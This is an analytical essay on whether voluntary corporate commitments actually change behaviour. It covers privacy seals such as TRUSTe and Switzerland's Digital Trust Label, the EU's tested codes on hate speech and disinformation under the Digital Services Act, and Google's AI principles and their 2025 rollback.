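Some writers suspect that companies use talk of ethical AI to mislead, and call the practice machinewashing, after greenwashing. Detecting it requires comparing what companies say with what they do. *Measuring machinewashing under the corporate digital responsibility theory* (Bernini, Ferretti and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to develop a method. The researchers noted that nobody had yet studied empirically whether companies pursue such strategies. They analysed the reports of ten Italian listed companies, each from a different industry, and compared how much information each report gave about the effects of digitalisation with how reliable that information was. A report that gives a lot of information with little reliability would be a warning sign.

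This is a useful screening test, because vague claims are easier to make than reliable ones. But a reliability rating drawn from a company's own report measures disclosure, not conduct. Ten companies, one from each industry, are too few to show how common machinewashing is. When a report looks suspicious, somebody has to test the company's systems to find out what it actually does.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

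Such tests have been run on TRUSTe, one of the oldest digital labels. It began in 1997 as a US non-profit and let websites display a privacy seal if they met its requirements. These mainly concerned whether a site disclosed what it did with visitors' data and followed its own privacy policy. A site with an unappealing policy could qualify as long as it disclosed the policy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011, earlier version 2006), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified websites with ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor ran automated tests that downloaded software from websites and signed up for their emails to look for spyware and spam. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the others, at about 5.4% compared with 2.5%.

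These percentages imply that untrustworthy sites were a little over twice as likely as honest ones to carry the seal. Suppose there are 100,000 sites, of which 2,500 are untrustworthy, and 1% of the 97,500 honest sites, or 975, carry the seal. For 5.4% of all certified sites to be untrustworthy, about 56 of the 2,500 untrustworthy sites must also carry it, which is 2.2% of them.

The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This comparison tested whether the difference arose simply because large commercial sites are more likely both to want a seal and to offer the downloads and newsletters that can fail a test.

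Privacy seals can suffer from adverse selection, in which the people most eager to take up an offer are those the other side least wants to attract. An insurer that asks no questions, for example, ends up with many customers who expect to make a claim. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it, but a site that makes money from spyware gains a great deal from looking safe. If both can get the seal for the same fee and similar effort, the dishonest site has more reason to buy it.

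An unaudited pledge that every firm signs is merely uninformative. The TRUSTe seal, had customers trusted it, would have steered them towards worse sites.

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American regulator that acts against deceptive business claims, announced a settlement with TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc. The company had told the public that it rechecked every certified business each year. According to the regulator, it skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

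Edelman first reported his result in 2006, when the period covered by the case was only beginning, so the skipped rechecks did not produce it. The requirements were already too easy for bad sites to meet. If TRUSTe had done every recheck on time, it would mostly have confirmed that the sites still met them.

### What a label needs to avoid this

As with the pledge, charging every firm a higher fee would not keep bad firms out, so the label's test has to be harder for bad firms to pass. Edelman's study also covers a rival seal, BBBOnline, which was run by the Better Business Bureau and had somewhat stricter requirements. Sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than sites without it. Modestly stricter requirements seem to have been enough to turn a seal from a bad sign into a good one, though there could be other explanations, since this compares only two schemes.

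The certifier also has to be willing to refuse and withdraw seals. This is awkward when the firms that carry the seals pay the certifier, because each refusal loses a customer immediately, while the damage from a bad seal comes later and falls partly on others. Publishing refusals and withdrawals would let outsiders see whether the certifier is doing its job, since if no firm ever loses the seal, either the members are exceptionally good or the test is weak.

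Good firms must have a reason to apply for a trust label. If consumers don't recognise the label, reputable firms may not bother, and the applicants will be firms that particularly need to look respectable. A new label is therefore most exposed to adverse selection in its first years, when its operator also most needs members and is most tempted to relax its standards for them.

### The Digital Trust Label and the D-seal

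Switzerland's Digital Trust Label is meant to meet the first requirement through an outside audit. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, began work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022. Doris Leuthard, the foundation's president and a former president of Switzerland, called it a "fair-trade label for the digital age". To earn the label, a digital service, such as an app or an online portal, has to meet 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and the fair treatment of users. Auditors from SGS, a Swiss testing and certification company, check whether the service meets the criteria. The foundation updated the criteria in 2024 to account for AI.

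A careless firm would find the Digital Trust Label's test much harder to pass than TRUSTe's. Judging by a small sample, the label seems to have attracted good firms rather than ones with something to hide. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) names Swiss Re, Swisscom, Swiss Post, Cisco and the insurance company wefox as early users. Swisscom and Swiss Re came first and fourth in Ethos' 2023 ranking.

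That is good news for customers who rely on the label, but it is weak evidence that the label improved anything, because Swisscom was apparently doing well before it applied. The label also covers a single service rather than the whole company, so a firm with forty apps can submit the one most likely to pass. Customers may then trust the other 39 more, even though nobody has audited them.

In January 2025 the foundation handed the label over to SGS. The move probably keeps the label in use, since SGS has offices around the world and plans to offer it internationally. It also removes a safeguard, because the foundation used to write the criteria that SGS applied. SGS now owns the standard and sells the audits, so it would gain customers by making the standard easier to meet. But it has a reason not to, since a scandal over one label could damage its reputation as a certifier and hurt the rest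 of its business.

SGS named five users and mentioned others in its announcement, but gave no total, no price, and no number of refusals or withdrawals. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how demanding the label is in practice. Five well-known users after three years suggest it remained a niche product.

Business associations and the Danish Consumer Council launched Denmark's D-seal in 2021 as a mark for companies that combine good IT security with responsible use of data. It applies to the company, so an applicant cannot put forward only its best product. The requirements depend on the company's size and how risky its use of data is, so a small online shop faces fewer demands than a firm that handles large amounts of sensitive information.

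Setting different requirements for different companies makes sense because requirements written for a bank would exclude a careful ten-person company that could never afford to document everything. But customers see the same seal on companies that have passed different tests, and few will look up which test a company passed. Involving a consumer organisation helps because it gives people who rely on the seal, and not just the companies that display it, a say in how it works.

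No study like Edelman's appears to exist for either label. The audits could supply much of the missing evidence about whether firms changed their conduct. At a first audit, an auditor notes which criteria the service fails, and the applicant then fixes the problems or gives up. If SGS reported, for example, that 30 applicants had failed 90 criteria between them at the first attempt, that 25 of them had corrected 70 of those failures, and that five had withdrawn, readers would learn what the firms had changed to pass and roughly how hard passing was. Some of those repairs would have happened anyway, and firms may fix other problems before the auditor arrives, so the figures would only estimate the label's effect. SGS could publish them without naming any applicants.

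## The European Union's codes on hate speech and disinformation

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Eight more services had joined by 2022, including Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The main one of the code's 12 commitments was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove any post that proved illegal. Unlike most of the promises in Germany's CDR Code, this commitment was specific enough that a company could be shown to have broken it. Outsiders could also check it without the companies' help, since anybody can report a post and see what happens to it.

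### Test notices

The Commission began testing the companies in late 2016 and repeated the tests roughly once a year, each lasting about six weeks. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the method. Civil society groups looked for posts they judged illegal under national law and reported them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignored a report, they tried again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms are supposed to handle faster. The groups recorded whether the platform replied, how long it took and whether the post came down. Twelve organisations took part in the first round. In the seventh, in spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices.

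Agence Europe reported that between the first and fifth rounds, the share of notices that companies assessed within 24 hours rose from 40% to 90%, and the share of posts they removed rose from 28% to 71%. The table lists all seven rounds by test date. The removal rates for individual companies come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Test | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed, all companies | Removed, Facebook | Removed, YouTube | Removed, Twitter |
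|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The groups sometimes reported posts that were arguably legal, so a perfect removal rate would be below 100%. Facebook disputed 15.5% of the notices it received in 2022 and removed 69.1% of the reported content. If all its disputes were justified, a perfect rate would have been 84.5%.

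The average also depends on how many notices the groups send to each company. In 2022 they sent 1,097 to Twitter, which removed 45%, and 423 to YouTube, which removed 90%. If those two numbers of notices had been swapped, the average would have been about 71%, as high as in the fifth round, even though no company had behaved differently. The figures for single companies are therefore a more reliable measure of their behavior than the average.

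The tests also cannot measure how much hate speech people see, because a company can meet the 24-hour target after most readers have already seen the post.

### What made removals rise

Facebook's removal rate for the reported posts rose from 28% to 67% in about six months. The code may have caused the increase, but so may the threat of legislation, and the companies may have tried harder during tests they knew about. There is no control group, because the founding members all signed together and the Commission tested only companies that had signed.

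Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, had been pressing the companies since August 2015. His ministry, which later founded the CDR Initiative, formed a task force with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A German civil society group, jugendschutz.net, tested the three companies between April 2016 and February 2017, using a method that the Commission later drew on. Maas decided that they were doing too little and published a draft law in March 2017 (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*). From January 2018 the resulting Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and exposed them to fines of up to €50 million.

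The average removal rate reached 70% in late 2017, before Germany could fine companies, and stayed between 70% and 72% for two years. The fines can't explain the rise, though the prospect of them might. German law gave companies no direct reason to remove posts in other countries, but in September 2017 the Commission announced that it would consider legislating for the whole EU. This fits Héritier and Eckert's "shadow of hierarchy". The test results cannot separate the effect of the code from the effect of the threat to legislate if it failed.

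There is better evidence on what the German law added. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared tweets by followers of right-wing populist parties in Germany and Austria. Twitter's promise under the EU code applied in both countries, so the code alone should not have made the two groups diverge. After the law took effect, the German accounts posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets about migration and similar topics than would be expected from the Austrian accounts. Andres and Slivko consider this a lower bound on the law's effect because they also found effects on users outside Germany.

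Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied tweets containing the word "refugee". The quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law became 19% less toxic relative to other users. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people chosen for their worst period tend to look milder later. Toxicity fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD, which is probably a safer estimate because the researchers did not choose these users for their past tweets. Anti-refugee incidents also fell more in towns where the AfD had more Facebook followers, by an additional 1% for each standard deviation in followers. The EU's tests did not measure effects on what people posted or on violence.

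### Companies that knew they were being watched

The Commission told the companies roughly when each test would take place. Several civil society groups also told Michalon that platforms could recognise a test from the unusual pattern of reports. One interviewee said of the companies' staff that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

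Tests outside the official period suggest that companies removed more content during it. The French anti-racism group Licra coordinated two rounds in 2019 and 2020 with a similar method, and most companies removed less within 24 hours than in the official rounds. Later "shadow" tests mostly found the same. When the Commission published its best results in June 2020, it acknowledged that an EU-funded project had found "slightly to significantly" lower removal rates at some companies at another time, EUbusiness reported.

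However, if companies tried harder in every test round, that would raise all their results, and it could explain the improvement over time only if they became better at spotting the tests or had more reason to do well in them. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of the testing groups, was already complaining in its 2016–17 annual report that the companies knew too much about the tests. So the official figures probably overstated everyday performance throughout, while at least part of the improvement was real.

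The official removal rate may have been a large overstatement. From January 2023, a project run by INACH and 21 other groups tested platforms continuously, so platforms had no set testing period to prepare for. In one INACH factsheet covering about 14,000 notices, platforms had removed roughly 30% of the reported posts, less than half the official rate for 2022. Part of the gap may be due to a different mix of countries and platforms, or to a real decline after 2022.

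### Why the figures fell

Between the 2021 and 2022 tests, every large platform except TikTok became slower at reviewing notices, so a change in where the groups sent their notices can't explain the fall in speed. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter can't either, because it came in October 2022, five months after the last test. Removal rates fell less uniformly. Facebook's and YouTube's dropped sharply between the 2019 and 2021 tests, while Twitter's rose, and YouTube's then recovered to 90%.

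Companies disputed slightly more notices than before, but Facebook's share rose only from 12% to 15.5% between 2021 and 2022. Civil society groups that ran their own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought the pandemic had drawn the platforms' attention to false claims about Covid. Companies also seem to have given priority to reports from experts. In 2021 the removal rate was 13.5 percentage points higher for posts reported by trusted flaggers than for posts reported by ordinary users, and in 2022 the gap was 25.4 points.

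The companies also had less to gain from good results after the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, between the fifth and sixth tests. If they had been performing well partly to avoid legislation, as Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict, they might have eased off then. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with an effect of the pandemic.

The Commission then cancelled the 2023 round because it was revising the code with the companies. A member of a civil society group told Michalon that the Commission did not want to add pressure during the negotiations. Civil society groups ran tests in 2023 and 2024 with Commission money instead, so there are no official figures between May 2022 and November 2025, the period in which Twitter changed owner and became X.

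### A code that companies report on themselves

The Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. They include platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers, and their promises include stopping disinformation from earning advertising money, labelling political advertisements, fighting fake accounts, and helping researchers and fact-checkers. Most of these promises can't be tested by sending platforms notices and checking whether they delete the content, because false claims are usually legal and the code doesn't simply require platforms to delete them. Most of the evidence instead comes from signatories' own reports on what they have done.

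In 2020 the EU's group of national media regulators, ERGA, found that the platforms' early reports were too general and contained too little data on individual countries for regulators to verify them. It recommended moving to co-regulation. In its own assessment that year, the Commission found that companies applied the code inconsistently across platforms and countries, had no common definitions and gave outsiders too little data to evaluate their work.

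The 2022 version was meant to fix this with standard reporting forms and figures for each country. When the first reports came out in early 2023, the Commission said that Twitter's was short of data and contained nothing on its commitments to fact-checkers. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the first comprehensive check of the platforms' reports, found that the companies had only partly complied, with required information missing or too vague to assess. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the first half of 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* and also found a gap between what platforms had formally committed to and what they could show they had done.

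The forms helped because readers could notice when a company left a box empty. But the completed answers were still the company's own claims. A platform may report how many posts it labelled, for example, without disclosing how many it missed. In an outside measurement in September 2023, the company TrustLab searched six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain for false or misleading posts and found the largest share on X. Because this compared the platforms at a single point in time, it cannot show whether signing the code had improved the other five.

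### X's exit and Google's withdrawal

X left the disinformation code in May 2023, a few months after the Commission criticised its report. It faced no penalty because the code was voluntary. The Transparency Centre's *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) lists 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not X. X stayed in the hate speech code, probably because that code deals with illegal posts, which platforms have to handle anyway, so leaving would have saved X little work. The disinformation code mostly asks for work on legal content.

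Other companies stayed in the code but promised less. In January 2025, as the code was about to come under the Digital Services Act, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, compared the platforms' new lists of commitments with those from 2022 and found that they had accepted 31% fewer measures, with the largest drop in commitments on fact-checking.

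American politics may have influenced the cuts, since Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States in the same month. But the companies also had a reason to cut their lists of commitments before independent auditors started checking them, since a promise is easy to keep on paper when nobody verifies it. The cuts suggest that the companies had not valued some of the earlier promises enough to defend them to an auditor.

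### Bringing the codes under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which entered into force in November 2022, requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and explain their decisions. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission and national regulators recognised the revised hate speech code under the Act on 20 January 2025, and recognition of the disinformation code took effect on 1 July. Both codes are now a form of co-regulation, which the EU has since also used for general-purpose AI.

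Now that the codes are recognised under the Digital Services Act, auditors check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. The Commission can also use the codes as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough to reduce its risks. Keeping the commitments helps a platform show that it complies with the Act. Breaking one is not an offence in itself, so to fine a platform the Commission would have to show that it had broken the Act.

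Joining the codes is still voluntary. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that any signatory may withdraw from the disinformation code, which now has 43 commitments. The Digital Services Act adds some pressure, because the Commission may take into account a large platform's unexplained refusal to join a code. Five of the 12 signatories of the hate speech code are too small for the Act's yearly audits.

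The 24-hour target also remains voluntary, and a platform may leave the code. The Act requires platforms to decide on reports in a "timely" way but sets no deadline in hours. Germany had a 24-hour limit for clearly illegal posts, backed by fines, but repealed it in 2024 along with most of the Network Enforcement Act to make way for the EU's rules. For German users, the code's target has replaced that limit.

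### The first test under the new rules

The revised hate speech code calls for a test of at most six weeks, which the Commission compares to "mystery shopping". The first ran in November and December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices, and the companies reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the posts. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says this met the commitment to review at least 50% of notices within 24 hours, but that the method had changed too much for comparison with earlier rounds.

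One difference is that companies could dispute notices or have them classified as errors. TikTok received 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. Some of the others had come through the wrong reporting channel, so excluding them may be fair, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Among the valid notices, TikTok removed 67.7% of the posts that organisations reported through ordinary channels.

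The groups' own figures vary more between companies. In INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which covers just under half of the participating groups, Instagram assessed 82% of notices within 24 hours. YouTube assessed about 20% in that time and gave no sign of having assessed 74% of its notices. The companies can therefore meet a 50% target collectively even if one of them falls far short. INACH also found that X often blocked a post only in the country where the group had reported it, which may satisfy national law but leaves the post visible elsewhere.

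INACH thought the results were considerably better than the previous year's. But civil society groups had organised the 2024 test themselves, while the 2025 test was an official one that the companies had agreed to join. The improvement could have come from the code's new legal status or from companies knowing the test was coming.

Results outside the test period point to the second explanation, at least for ordinary users. The Slovak group digiQ monitored platforms in 2025. According to INACH's summary of *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess an ordinary notice about illegal content. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online. Speed, which the code's headline target measures, is therefore a poor guide to whether a platform makes the right decision. Platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content that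 digiQ reported through expert channels.

### Audits and fines

The second yearly round of audits under the Act, published in late 2025, was the first to include the hate speech code. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine *Compact*, found that five of the seven large signatories reported results on the code. TikTok had not yet included it, and X did not report on each commitment separately. Large platforms that signed the disinformation code were due for their first audit on it in the 2025–26 round.

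Auditors have been willing to criticise their clients. In the 2025 round, they gave 19 platforms a negative overall opinion, and only one, the adult site Stripchat, passed without comment. Results for individual obligations were much better, with 79% positive and 6% negative, compared with 72% and 11% the year before. A platform can pass nearly every obligation and still fail overall.

But a positive audit result can mean different things. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared eight audit reports on platforms' obligation to give influencers a way to disclose paid content. The auditors had measured different things and defined compliance differently. The codes may be easier to audit where they contain a number, as the 24-hour commitment does, than where they ask platforms to support researchers or fact-checkers.

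A negative audit doesn't force a company to change either. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub refused for a second year to introduce age checks across its site, and that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors both times. They also caution that the risk reports and audits don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. Some of the 2026 documents were still unpublished on 1 December.

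The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for reasons that included misleading verification badges and poor transparency about advertising. In 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Neither fine punished a company for breaking a promise in the hate speech or disinformation code. TikTok avoided a fine in its advertising case by making binding commitments. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) names children's safety and addictive design as the themes of enforcement in 2026.

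Users are still challenging the platforms' decisions. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Act, received more than 24,000 cases in the year to March 2026 and concluded that platforms were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules.

### Did the codes build the law or delay it?

In a 2021 press release, *EU Code of Conduct against illegal hate speech online*, the European Commission argued that several duties in the planned Digital Services Act, including clear reporting systems, priority for trusted flaggers and feedback to users, came from the hate speech code and its tests. The tests had measured feedback for years and found that some companies gave little. In 2022, YouTube replied to only 13.5% of notices. The code also gave many civil society groups practice in testing platforms and a working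 relationship with them. Lawmakers could not have drawn on any of this experience if they had written the law in 2016.

Critics can answer that the companies had seven years without binding EU rules, until the Act's obligations for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Germany went from a draft law to fines in only ten months, and its law reduced hateful tweets beyond whatever the code achieved. The Commission headed its 2019 evaluation "self-regulation works". Its vice-president Věra Jourová called the code a "success story" in June 2020, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020). If the tests exaggerated what companies did day to day, they also weakened the case for legislating.

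Germany also started with a voluntary arrangement and published tests, but Maas published a draft law about a year and a half after he began pressing the companies, because he thought they were doing too little. A voluntary stage can therefore speed up a law if the authority sets a date for judging the results and measures them when companies aren't expecting it. The EU did neither at first. The hate speech code probably improved the eventual law but also made it easier to postpone.

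The argument about delay is weaker for disinformation. Most disinformation is legal, so an earlier law could hardly have ordered platforms to delete it, and governments would have struggled to agree on what else to require. The code gave regulators several years of reports, and although many were poor, regulators learned from them what data to ask for. But by the time auditors began to check the companies' promises, X had left the code and the other companies had dropped nearly a third of their promises.

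## Ethics principles and pledges by technology companies

The European Commission negotiated the platform codes and tested whether companies kept them, but a company writes and interprets its own ethics principles and can change them whenever it likes. In one well-documented example, Google's AI Principles included a list of things Google promised not to do, and Google removed the list less than seven years later.

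### What Google ruled out in 2018

In 2018 Google was supplying the US military with AI to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and that dozens resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Within days, on 7 June, it published its AI principles, CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported.

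Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
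- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google weakened its promise on overall harm by allowing itself to proceed wherever it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Its promise on surveillance did not list the norms that surveillance had to respect. The promise on weapons was the firmest, but it was still open to interpretation. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, and whether it "directly" helps to injure people depends on how the military uses the labels. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

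### What Google refused and accepted

Google said it would judge each likely use by how close it was to a harmful use, how widely available the technology already was, how many people it would affect, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. In December 2018 it described three levels of review: a team for first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. It reported that it had done more than 100 reviews and that most found no conflict with the principles.

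In 2018, Google publicly held back a general-purpose facial recognition service, and it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. These two refusals are the best evidence that the principles changed what Google did. But Google also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications JEDI required, so it may have given up little by withdrawing. It did not publish a full record of its decisions, so outsiders know only the cases that Google or journalists chose to reveal.

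The best-known project Google accepted while the list was in force is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 in which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers as customers. Even if Google's description is right, the contract made its promise harder to keep, because keeping it requires being able to cut off a customer who starts a use Google has ruled out.

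### The removal of the list

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that they were still on the page on 30 January. Google replaced them with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with aims that include international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The text still mentioned law and human rights, but no longer as a limit on what Google would build.

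Google gave two reasons for removing language on weapons from its AI principles. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

Rapid change is a good reason to revise the principles, because a general-purpose model is hard to sort by its main purpose, as the 2018 list required. It doesn't explain why Google had to drop the promise, since a seller can still forbid customers to use a model for weapons. The argument about democracies does, since it implies that a company in a democracy should help its armed forces. But people were already making that argument in 2018, when Google made the promise anyway. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic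 were working with defence contractors, so Google would probably have lost more by staying out.

*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise. Google could reply that it said in 2018 it was willing to adapt its approach. It had never committed to giving notice or consulting anyone before a change.

A promise like this can still influence some decisions. Suppose that taking weapons work would cost a company €5 million in goodwill, plus €10 million in bad publicity if it first had to withdraw a published promise. Without the promise, it would turn down weapons contracts that earned it less than €5 million. The promise would raise that threshold to €15 million, so it would change the company's decision only on contracts that earned between those amounts. The company would rewrite the promise to take a contract that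 earned it €50 million. The same applies to the safety frameworks of AI developers, who can also rewrite them.

In April 2026 Google announced a contract to supply AI for classified work at the Pentagon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department named eight companies with such agreements. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, says the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI Principles, which no longer include a ban on weapons.

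Removing the list may not have caused Google to sign, since seven other companies made similar agreements and Google had accepted Nimbus with the list in place. But if the 2018 promise had still been on its website, Google would have had to either argue that the contract was compatible with it or openly break it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls Hassabis insisting after the signing that the principles "haven't changed", which could be true only of the period since February 2025.

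### A joint pledge on elections

A company can't change a joint pledge on its own, but it can choose not to say whether it is keeping it. In February 2024, 20 technology companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord later had 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, detecting deceptive content and telling the public what they were doing about it. The Brennan Center (2024), an American law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

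A year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the signatories had reported. They could report by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, posting an update on the accord's website in September, or replying to the Brennan Center in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted an update and fewer than half replied to the Brennan Center. Companies had more reason to answer Warner because he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the December response may also have been lower because the American election was over.

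The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' reports as true and gave each company its best rating from three opportunities to report. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had filed no report, and the rest to companies whose reports omitted a commitment. The ratings therefore measure what companies reported and don't establish whether they acted.

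Some companies also cited work that began before the accord. The Brennan Center (2025) judged that Adobe had met its commitment to develop protective technology, and Adobe's evidence included two initiatives it had co-founded in 2019 to trace the origin of digital content. The chip designer Arm cited its membership of a 2018 cybersecurity accord, another voluntary pledge, as evidence that it had kept its commitments.

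AI disrupted the 2024 elections less than many people had feared. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives AI laboratories and public policies some of the credit. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, think there is too little data for firm conclusions. No figures compare the amount of deceptive content with and without the companies' accord, so nobody can tell whether the companies reduced the threat or people had overestimated it.

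The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for audits and that independent experts supervise the auditors. This would avoid the weakness of privacy seals, which is that each firm pays its own certifier. The same arrangement could also be used for the safety promises that AI companies have made to governments. In an open letter, the election security group Verified Voting has asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish regular transparency reports.

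### Does reading a code change decisions?

Principles could still matter if they influenced the people who build the products. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

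In each of 11 scenarios, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the material did not change this result.

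The experiment makes it unlikely that reading a code has a large effect on individual choices, but it could have missed a small one. By a rough calculation, a test of this size would reliably detect a difference between the two groups of professionals only if it exceeded 25 percentage points. The control group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the test compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants reported what they would do, with no boss or deadline involved. Earlier experiments outside software had mixed results, though several found fewer unethical choices when a code was present.

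The experiment by McNamara and colleagues tested only the text of a code, so it also cannot measure what a company achieves by putting one into practice. A company can require a review before launch, discipline people who ignore the rules or protect an engineer who refuses an order.

The study also found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. The researchers hadn't assigned this knowledge at random, so the difference may arise because students who follow such news are more cautious. But the result suggests that training built on real scandals is worth testing against training built on principles.

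### Ethics teams and product launches

Many technology companies have hired specialists to apply their principles to product decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work and found that it had become more professional. Fairness tests that enthusiasts once improvised are now often part of a set procedure. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave the work lower priority than developing AI, and leaders often pushed back when it would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff experienced than of how far products changed.

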